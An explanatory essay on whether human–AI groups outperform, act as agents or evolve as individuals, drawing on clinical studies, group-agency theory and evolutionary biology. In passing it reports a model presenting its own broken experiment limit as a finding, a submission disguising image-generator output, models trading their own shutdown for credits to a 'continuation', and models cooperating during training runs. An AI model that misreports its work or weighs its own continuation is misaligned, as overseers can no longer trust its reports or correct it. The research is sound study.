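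In the three successes, the clinicians started out at least slightly more accurate than the AI. The gains over the clinicians alone were about 1.5, 3 and 9 percentage points, and the largest came from a study with only seven orthopaedic doctors. The 2024 analysis found much the same tendency, with synergy where people were stronger than the AI and losses where they were weaker. This weakens the case for a mixed superintelligence, which would presumably include AI that is stronger than people at most things.

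Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't fit this explanation very well. In all four failures, clinicians who were right rarely gave way to an AI that was wrong. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer, 84 per cent of the time with the knee scans. They seem to have trusted the AI too little rather than too much. They may have had reasons for this, especially as most of the seven data sets used a simulated AI. But trusting it more in general would only have moved them towards the AI's level, and to exceed that level they would have had to know which of its answers to doubt.

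### A vote instead of a decision

People can also contribute without deciding whether to believe the AI. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 physician responses from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They gave the cases to five AI models and used a formula to combine the models' answers with the physicians'.

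Each physician or model supplies a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The first diagnosis gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The formula multiplies these points by a weight that depends on how accurate that physician or model has been on other cases. Suppose an AI with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician with a weight of 1 lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1.2 points and the clot gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the clot wins even though the AI has the higher weight. This could not happen if each gave a single yes or no, because the answer with the higher weight would always win.

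Mixed groups of physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, groups of physicians and groups of models. The five models combined outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians, but adding physicians still improved the result because people and models make different mistakes. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and a single physician named it in roughly a third of those. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely to give the same wrong answer than two models were. A mediocre physician can therefore improve a group of four models more than a fifth model that shares their errors.

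This is real synergy, but the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper came out. Adding physicians improved the best model's results least. The platform also chooses cases for their educational value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what a hospital could expect. Nobody has shown that physicians would still improve the answers of a late-2026 model in this way.

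The physicians in this study only supply opinions, which the formula combines with the AI's. They don't supervise the AI or approve its conclusions, and they don't even need to see them. A collective could therefore become more capable by including people without giving any of them more control over what it does.

### Practice and feedback

People in the other experiments may not have had enough chance to learn when to trust the AI, which takes time and feedback on who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis offered both. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials. Only ten had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

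Average synergy was g = 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Plausibly, an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see some persuasive explanations turn out to be wrong before they can use explanations well.

These estimates are very uncertain, except for the loss with unchecked explanations. The interval for explanations with feedback is −0.18 to 0.48, based on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may just have had easier tasks or better-matched partners. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this. In three studies that recorded each trial separately, they also found that people learned to agree with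 a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would have helped the radiologists, but people who only learn to agree with the AI can at most match its performance.

Feedback is also scarcer at work than in a laboratory. If the twenty-person firm's agents repair one flaw and create another, nobody may notice for months. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, and what the staff learned about when to distrust the old one may not apply to the new one.

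### Cyborg periods

Whether people add anything to what AI can do alone changes over time, and the timing differs between fields. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, who write about AI strategy, divide the history of each field into as many as three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may help them somewhat. In the cyborg period, the two are roughly comparable but have different strengths, and teams of both outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add almost nothing or make the results worse. A field might pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it.

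Chess went through all three. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, but people could still contribute. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an internet tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at using their programs, for instance by directing them to positions that needed closer analysis. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrides one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to fix a bad one. In terms of the 100 scans, the cases where only the person is right have become too few, and too hard to recognise, to be worth looking for.

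The experiments suggest that comparable ability and different strengths make it possible for people and AI together to outperform either alone, but that the team also needs a good way of combining its members' judgements. Most of the clinicians in the seven data sets didn't have one. Kulveit and Hadshar treat the first two conditions as enough. A field can therefore be in a cyborg period for teams that know how to work with AI and already past it for everyone else. With the models of 2024, diagnosis could count as being in a cyborg period if a formula combined the answers, but perhaps not if a doctor did.

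They also argue that even short cyborg periods could be pivotal, because people working with AI have more power than people have ever had and can still influence what happens next. They consider a few fields especially important, including research, persuasion and the coordination of large groups. If these fields enter and leave their cyborg periods at different times, a mixed group could, for example, be superhuman at persuasion while its members were still working out how to govern it. This is conjecture, and we can't infer from one finished example in a board game how long the period will last in research or business.

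### What people still add in late 2026

Few experiments with the newest models compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. But tests of AI alone show where people are still ahead, which is where they are most likely to be able to help.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would reject or send back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not return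 an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who knew how the experiment worked could have corrected this in a minute once they noticed it.

By November the best score had risen to about 82 per cent. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that letting the AI settle disagreements would not produce synergy either. Meanwhile, fewer tasks now need people. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its October test because one model could usually produce an acceptable chart in a single try, and its staff now partly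 leave that job to AI.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than a year later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for the newest version. Professionals still do better on most of these projects, but their lead is shrinking fast.

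The index also shows that this lead is uneven. The agents' success rate doesn't fall on projects that take people longer. Models finish some work in minutes that takes a professional hours, such as digital art or coding, but they could not yet transcribe music or try out a video game in real time. That pattern favours division of labour, since a manager could outperform both people and AI by giving each project to whichever does it better. But the manager has to know which is better at each project, and so far that has required a person. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models. When it assessed newer ones, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover that one of GPT-5.5's submissions, an attractive picture of a bathroom, came from an image generator and did not match the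 crude 3D model behind it.

Mistakes like this are easy to understand once somebody has found them. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest model still falls well behind people in important areas, but its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. If so, people will find it harder to override AI correctly while they still need to. For example, learning to distrust an AI's judgment about what matters is much harder than learning to distrust its invented references.

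In mathematics and computer science, AI has begun to supply the main ideas. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

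Other researchers describe a more even split of the work. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on a related network problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a first algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard. The human researchers then simplified both, replaced part of the algorithm and connected the proof to earlier work. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that the researchers developed the ideas in discussion with ChatGPT-6 Astra and checked the results themselves. These are people's accounts of their own contributions. Nobody ran the same projects without the human researchers, and the AI might have simplified its own proof if asked.

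Computers may also take over checking from people. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree paper, comes with files in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody needs to read a proof in that form to know that it is correct, although people may still want to read it to understand why.

AI has done less well at inventing ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A likely reason AI does better at proofs is that a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a training experiment can fail for dozens of reasons,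 and someone has to judge which result is worth pursuing.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, claims more broadly that human scientists are still superior in several ways, including their feel for how experiments work in practice, social intelligence, moral responsibility and ability to tell important questions from merely tractable ones. King has built robot scientists since the early 2000s, so the list is an informed judgement, but it is not a measurement. The experiments on teams could not confirm most of it, because the experimenters had already chosen the question and decided what would count as a good answer. If people contribute mainly by choosing a group's goals, they could be essential to the group without improving its score in such experiments.

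## Whether a mixed group can have goals of its own

Even if people choose a group's goals, the group may pursue something most of them voted against. A group agent is a group that forms and acts on judgements and goals attributable to the group itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a leading theory of such groups, and List extended it to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

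List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, which work as its beliefs, has states representing how it would like things to be, which work as its goals, and can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. The definition doesn't specify what these states consist of. A firm's belief that a product is safe might consist of a test report that every department relies on, and its goal of doubling sales might consist of a budget target with bonuses for reaching it.

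List therefore regards group agents as a kind of AI that runs on people and their procedures instead of electronics, and expects new technology to blur the boundary between the two kinds. In the twenty-person firm, the sales target could sit in a database that thousands of agents consult every hour and the staff revise every quarter. If a target in a filing cabinet can be a firm's goal, this one presumably can too. Philosophers have begun to discuss such mixed groups directly. The University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human–AI group agent could deserve blame.

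But a firm's goals might just be shorthand for the goals of its managers. On an older view, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes alongside List's, a collective has only the combined agency of its members. List replies that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing aims to them, which is a provisional reason to think the aims are real. That seems fairly weak by itself, since a useful shorthand could be just as hard to give up. A better argument that groups have goals of their own comes from voting.

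### Three votes on a launch

Suppose two managers, Ana and Ben, and an AI have to decide whether to launch a product. They agree to launch it only if it is safe and customers want it.

| | Is it safe? | Do customers want it? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Most members think the product is safe, most think customers want it, and most oppose launching it.

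The group could restore consistency by voting only on the launch. It would reject the launch, but it would have no agreed reason for this and couldn't tell its engineers what to fix. Alternatively, it could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows. Both conditions would pass, so the product would go on sale even though Ana and Ben opposed it. Only the AI was in favour, although it had one vote out of three and deceived nobody. The procedure causes this result, not the presence of an AI, because the launch would still have gone ahead against the wishes of two members if Ana and the AI had swapped opinions.

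With a third condition, the group can even launch a product that no member thinks it should launch. Suppose the product also has to be legal, and each member doubts a different condition. Every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three members oppose the launch.

List (2012) explains in *Judgment aggregation* that the problem goes beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on questions linked like these, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must accept any combination of consistent opinions, always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements, decide every question in the same way using only the members' opinions on that question, and give everyone equal weight. Pauly and van Hees later showed that dropping just the equal-weight condition leaves only dictatorships, in which one member's opinions always become the group's.

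A group can avoid both contradictions and a dictator by letting some votes take priority over others, as Ana and Ben's group did when it voted on the conditions. But somebody has to choose which votes take priority. In a mixed group, an AI that drafts the agenda and reconciles the votes could end up making that choice without anyone intending it.

A decision to launch is a judgement, not a goal. But List points out that accepting a proposition could mean wanting it to be true instead of believing it, so the same contradictions can arise over aims. A judgement can also turn into a goal if the group makes plans that depend on it. If next year's budget depends on the product's success, Ana and Ben will spend the year working towards something they voted against, and it would be odd to call the firm's aim shorthand for theirs. A sceptic could reply that Ana and Ben accepted the voting procedure,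 which explains everything they do. That seems right for three voters, because we can follow each step. But in practice nobody could explain the behaviour of the firm's four thousand agents this way, and treating the firm as having aims may be the only way to predict what it does.

### Results without aims

Many groups produce predictable results without aiming at them. List does not count the pedestrians on a street as a group agent, or even workers on strike, who cooperate deliberately but remain separate agents. A market is a harder case because it responds to events in an orderly way. If frost destroys half the orange crop, the price rises, some juice makers switch to apples, and the remaining oranges go to the buyers who will pay most for them. The aims of the buyers and sellers explain all of this. Nobody has to intend the overall outcome, and nothing in the market represents it as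 a target.

Steady results are weak evidence that a group has a goal unless something in the group also represents the result and corrects members who stray from it. When drivers all look for the quickest route, for example, travel times on alternative roads tend to even out. If the police close a road, the times on the others even out again, even as individual drivers come and go. The traffic behaves as if it had a goal, but if drivers began to prefer scenic roads, nothing would pull them back. A firm with a sales target, by contrast, would retrain or replace salespeople who lost interest in selling.

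The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. Christian List takes successful prediction as good evidence of agency but thinks a real agent must also have the beliefs and goals we attribute to it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take a mathematical approach closer to Dennett's in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They ask whether a model that treats the group as one agent correctly predicts how its behaviour changes when something about its members or their circumstances changes. The predictions must rule out some behaviour, because anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

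Researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country chose how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted the new pollution levels as if each country were a single agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with a guess that pollution would stay the same. When each country used the median vote, treating it as one agent reduced the error by 89 per cent. The reduction was 95 per cent under a system that picks the level with the greatest total benefit and charges each voter for the loss their vote causes others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9 per cent worse than the guess. The model is deliberately simple and is weak evidence about real countries, but it shows that the decision procedure can determine whether a population behaves like one agent.

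Jørgensen and colleagues also analyse a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part, the actor, chooses the actions that the other part, the critic, rates most highly. The critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part tries to get the reward, but the researchers prove that, in a one-step version, the pair behaves like a single agent that does. A standard check of each part separately finds no incentive to manipulate its surroundings, although the pair has one. A firm could have the same structure. Its agents might do whatever a forecast predicts will bring in the most revenue, while its analysts try only to make the forecast accurate. Together they would pursue revenue, even though nobody at the firm had that aim.

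AI agents can also create shared commitments that nobody gave them. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay, describes agents that coordinated through a message board, but does not call them a full group agent. Still, the agents treated assignments and conventions on the board as reasons to act, so an agent's original task did not fully explain what it did. The most visible coordinator was not the project's only author, and removing such a leader might leave the shared plan intact, just as a firm can keep its strategy when its chief executive leaves.

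If a group has a goal, people may be able to change it by rewriting its target or voting procedure. A market has no target to rewrite, so people would have to change prices, rules or the traders' aims. Making a group less capable would not change its goal, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the emergence of dangerous goals separately from that of dangerous capabilities.

### A shared memory

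A group agent in List's sense doesn't need anything like a human mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even if a human–AI composite had already become a single unit in evolution, it would need more to be a single thinking individual. Its human and artificial parts would have to maintain and revise a common understanding of events, so that working together changed what the whole could remember and think about.

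Suppose the firm's agents accidentally took a customer's website offline in March. To meet Shi's criteria, the staff's recollections would have to change the agents' record of what happened, and that record would have to change how the staff remembered and reasoned about it. This shared account would have to last beyond one conversation, and the firm would have to be able to use it for different purposes, such as planning repairs and calming the customer. Correcting a mistake in the account would have to affect what people and agents did later.

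Shi describes five levels of integration, which need not occur in order:

- People can use AI for a task and stop without changing their mental habits.
- AI can support a person's thinking while the person keeps control of the goals.
- People and AI can develop stable routines in which each responds to the other.
- Shared records can make the future behaviour of both depend on their joint history.
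- Both can take part in a shared understanding that fits human goals and remains open to correction.

The first two are common today and the third is emerging. Shi considers the fourth possible in agents and workflows, but says nobody has established the fifth. The firm might reach the fourth if its agents kept long-term records of their dealings with the staff.

Shi acknowledges that this is a theoretical choice, based on what flexible human thought requires. The choice makes the levels awkward to use for judging danger, because the highest level requires agreement with human goals and human control over corrections. A composite that worked against its own staff would therefore not qualify, however coherent it was. A firm could fall well short of being a cognitive individual and still be a group agent that pursued market share at everyone's expense.

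### Members who refuse

List accepts that a group can be an agent even when its members struggle over its direction, as long as its aims still help to explain its overall behaviour. But conflict can limit how far a group will go to pursue those aims. In the Arbital entry on corporations, Yudkowsky points out that executives may give up profits for fear of prosecution. Employees will not do whatever it takes to keep their company alive. Even if a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefit.

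Members' objections are most likely to stop a group's plan when it would hurt the members themselves. Yudkowsky allows that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but he thinks even their staff might object to a plan that would kill them too. Tobacco company employees had much less to lose when the harm fell on customers.

Refusals can still stop a plan that needs many people. If each of twenty employees independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Real employees influence each other and worry about their jobs, so the real chance would probably be higher, but whoever proposed the plan would still have to persuade a lot of people.

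### When the staff are copies

This kind of conflict largely disappears in Shulman's superorganisms of copied brain software, because the copies would start with the same motives and loyalties. An organisation could test one exhaustively, save the version it trusted, and run as many copies as it needed. The copies' values might drift apart with different experiences, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its army, police force and bureaucracy with such copies, and perhaps have one watch each resident. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

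Threats against individual members would have little effect on such a group. Shulman imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. The members of a superorganism would regard those losses as no worse than the deletion and replacement they already accept every day, because the group could soon replace them.

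A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model and restart them without their consent. Suppose that copies took over all twenty jobs in the earlier example and that the model, like each person, had a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If every copy responded in the same way, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none refused, compared with 12 per cent for the people. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) mentions modelling such copies as one forgetful agent, which decides for every player without remembering what it decided for the others. Uniformity could also make a refusal harder to get around, because the company couldn't find a more compliant copy and would have to change the request or use a different model.

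Being copies doesn't guarantee that agents will be loyal to each other. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models in a simulated world where they had to earn credits to keep running and could choose how to divide work and pay with another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits. It almost never did so for a "fork", although the researchers otherwise described the two in identical words. Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every other model, related or not, but was more willing to let a model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. Neither pattern matches the reliable loyalty between copies that Shulman describes. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly change these results, but they expect future models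 to have more stable attitudes.

They also discuss real incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that reduced an individual agent's chance of completing its own task. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the agents valued the group's success for its own sake or helped similar agents because they shared the same goals. Agents that value the group should keep cooperating even when their interests conflict with those of other copies, while agents that only share goals should stop when those goals diverge.

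Copies can also be bad at working together. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) argues that similarity helps agents choose the same action but can make it harder for them to deliberately choose different ones, as they would need to when dividing up a list of repairs. In its experiments, telling models they were playing against an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the outcome. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had to cooperate without agreeing on a convention beforehand often failed to settle on the same one.

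Copies will then diverge further as they receive different tasks and information. A sales agent told to close deals and a security agent told to find faults could disagree about almost every product. Even copies with identical values could cast the three votes in the table, if one had seen a failed safety test and another a disappointing customer survey. So a firm made up entirely of copies could still reach a judgement that most of them reject.

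But an agent can judge that a product is unsafe, lose the vote and still help to sell it. Human employees might do the same, but they have more reason to refuse because they have lives outside the firm and can go to prison. Giving copies different information can make refusal less likely if each copy sees only a harmless-looking part of a plan. A firm can also limit divergence much as Shulman's superorganisms do, by restarting its agents from the same saved state after every job. The agents then forget whatever they learned, which gives firms a reason to let them keep their memories and diverge.

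The twenty people at the firm could still refuse to cooperate, and the law could still punish them. But they can object only to what they notice, and they have time to read just 2 per cent of the repairs.

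## Whether human–AI groups could evolve as single individuals

If firms could found copies of themselves, and those whose staff objected least founded the most copies, staff in later firms would object less and less, without anyone planning it. That would be natural selection acting on groups. A few evolutionary biologists think this could happen to groups of people and AI, and that the people and AI might eventually become a single unit, much as the ancestors of our cells did.

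### Bees, colonies and cells

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some of the variation affects how many offspring an individual leaves. These individuals can be groups of animals. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the example of beehives. Hives differ from each other and found daughter hives, which resemble them because the bees descend from a single queen. Hives therefore evolve as units, and so do the bees and their cells. Selection at one level can work against selection at another. A cell that keeps dividing when it should stop multiplies faster than its neighbours, but the resulting tumour may kill the animal.

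In a transition in individuality, groups become able to evolve by natural selection as wholes, and their members stop reproducing independently. The members may be relatives, like the cells of an animal, or different organisms, as in the origin of the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind found in animals, plants and fungi. In the usual account, an archaeon, a type of single-celled microbe, took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Once the bacterium lived inside the archaeon, neither could leave descendants unless both did, so changes that helped the pair helped each of them. Complex cells probably didn't originate in a single event. According to IRB Barcelona, a research institute, a 2026 study led by Toni Gabaldón suggests that they had a longer history than one merger, though mitochondria remain central to it.

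It is hard to explain how groups begin to reproduce, because one would expect something as complicated as reproduction to come from selection between groups, and that selection requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks that the surroundings can at first make up for the missing ability. For example, microbes in a pond might be able to reach the oxygen at the surface only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat then drifts over and starts a new one. The cells have no ability to form a group that reproduces, but the spacing of the reeds makes the mats behave like parents and offspring. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding. He expects that selection among mats would gradually produce cells that could form reproducing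 groups without the reeds.

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested a similar idea with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They started a community in each of 60 small wells with an equal mixture of the two strains. Every two days they picked 30 communities and started two new ones from each, using samples of about 100 cells. When they picked at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities with the most even mixtures, both strains survived.

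So a rule imposed from outside can keep two partners together even if one would otherwise crowd out the other. The experiment did not show that they would stay together without the rule. But in a mathematical model that Rainey cites, the strains evolve ways to restore the right mixture, and new communities still resemble their parents after the rule is removed.

### An AI for every child

Rainey thinks it very unlikely that human societies will become like beehives. A government could in principle divide people into groups, forbid them to move or have children outside their group, and split the most successful groups in two. But the new groups might not resemble the old ones, and members would have strong reasons to cheat. The arrangement would last only as long as somebody outside the groups enforced it.

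A pair of one person and one AI would be much simpler, because people already have children who resemble them. In his 2023 paper, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The AI would have learned from the parent, so the child would inherit both the parent's genes and software adapted to someone similar. If some combinations of genes and software led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination. Rainey expects people and their devices to become so dependent on each other that the law would no longer be needed.

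He points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. He argues that because an AI can learn from its owner and respond immediately, the two can become dependent on each other much faster than a person and a hammer, even though people have made hammers for a very long time and their designs improve. He worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what children receive.

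Rainey called this kind of transition "imminently realizable". That was true only in that a government could start one with existing technology. A law requiring every family to hand down phones for generations would be a much bigger step than a family simply handing one down.

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, described a much larger system, an AI spread throughout society that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function", in a passage that Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. The AI would advise people, mediate between them and learn from them, and competition might produce it without anyone designing the whole. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would reproduce and supply energy, and the AI would handle information.

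The early signs the institute lists are signs of dependence. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how they behave. Those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to stop. But people can depend on something without reproducing jointly with it, just as they depend on the electricity grid. In a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi similarly observes that people and AI could think together more and more closely without becoming a new unit of selection.

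### Which composites could have offspring

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats this difference more carefully. "Autogenic" means generated from within. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion came from outside, whereas people made AI themselves. Most things that a species makes, such as tools and language, affect its evolution without becoming part of a new individual. A few products escape and evolve as separate lineages, as some tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have done, spreading from animal to animal for many generations at their hosts' expense. Rainey asks whether a product could instead become part of how its makers reproduce, and describes three routes by which people and AI might come close to this.

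One route is an AI that persists without reproducing, as today's large language models broadly do. Such an AI changes when its makers retrain it and keep the improvements, and it could affect human evolution, for instance by influencing who meets whom. Rainey considers a society in which people could have children only in partnership with a particular AI system. Even there, the people would reproduce while the AI only persisted, so the composite of the two would have no offspring. The worldwide AI of the 2025 article therefore falls short of a full transition. If only one such system existed, there would also be no differences between systems for selection to act on.

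On another route, AI systems make varied copies of themselves, compete, and evolve as lineages of their own. People could then pair up with them, as the archaeon did with the bacterium, and the pairs could become individuals if they stayed together and reproduced together. Rainey explained in 2023 that people and their microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and never exchanged any afterwards. Staying together would be difficult for people and AI systems because software seldom spreads only from parent to child. A popular program can reach a million strangers in a day, and its spread doesn't depend on their having children. Rainey also expects people and AI systems in such pairs to have conflicting interests, which they would need some way of policing.

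The last route is the one from 2023, in which children inherit an AI from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because person and AI would have joint descendants from the start. Only this route and the pairing of people with AI lineages could produce a composite that reproduces, and the two could have much the same result. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict that any of this will happen, a noticeable retreat from the earlier claim of "imminently realizable".

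### A firm that copies itself

Rainey also discusses businesses, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. They could if they stored their routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI that someone could copy. The copy could then recruit new people and run a firm much like the original.

Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short account of preliminary theoretical results. Organisations rarely copy themselves today because training people and transferring a structure takes a lot of resources. AI agents could greatly reduce the resources needed, because they can learn from the people they work with and pass on everything they learn to their copies. Where a copied firm needed people, it could hire and train them. Firms that earned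 too little could not afford to found copies, so selection would occur. Schönfeldt suggests that political and religious organisations might evolve in the same way. Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about businesses, so their two papers don't support each other independently.

The twenty-person firm could probably do this within weeks. It could copy its four thousand agents, along with all their records of past repairs, difficult customers and how the staff settled arguments. A new owner in another city could then hire twenty people, who would learn the firm's habits from the agents. Fast-food chains already do something similar with manuals and training courses. But a branch that head office still owns and can redesign is arguably part of a growing firm rather than its offspring.

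Breeders of plants and animals use a simple formula to predict how far selection will change an average in one generation:

R = h²S.

S is the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per offspring, minus the whole population's average. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of a parent's difference from the average that its offspring inherit.

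Suppose that firms leave an average of 40 per cent of their decisions to AI, but those that start copies of themselves leave an average of 60 per cent. The difference, S, is 20 percentage points. If the resemblance between parent and copy is 0.5, the change in the average from one generation to the next, R, is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, so the next generation's average is 50 per cent. If copies don't resemble their parents at all, the average stays at 40 per cent, however well the firms that rely on AI do.

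Portable AI matters in this calculation mainly because it could raise h². A new firm founded on exact copies of four thousand agents might be less likely to drift back towards what everyone else does than one founded on memories and a few documents. If h² were close to 1, the average would rise to nearly 60 per cent in a single generation. But AI could also reduce S. If every firm rented the same model and gave it similar instructions, there would be few differences for selection to act on.

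The people in a human–AI group would not have to evolve, or even change their minds, for the group to evolve as a single individual. Rainey thinks firms would probably select, train and keep people to the extent that they complied with the AI's routines. Those who refused would work elsewhere. In Wheeler's mixed ant colonies, the amazon ants reproduce and take their workers from other nests. A firm that copied its AI agents and hired its people would put the AI in the amazons' position, except that its workers would have chosen to apply.

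For the same reason, this is hardly a transition in individuality for the people. Schönfeldt argues that belonging to a successful firm would increase its members' evolutionary fitness. That makes sense for the agents, because more firms would mean more copies of them. Employees may earn more, but people who earn more don't necessarily have more children, and their children don't inherit the job. The staff would still reproduce separately from the firm.

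### Like mitochondria

In every known transition the parts have lost autonomy, and Rainey warns that people could lose theirs. When an archaeon and a bacterium joined to form the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that whoever starts such a partnership will control it. If selection came to act on people and AI together, the AI might be better placed to manage information and coordinate reproduction, even though people had made it. People could then become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are.

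In the Max Planck Institute's 2025 announcement, Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That may be true, but people, presumably unlike mitochondria in a cell, have interests of their own that a stable organisation could ignore. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that both authors want people to steer the process so that they keep their agency.

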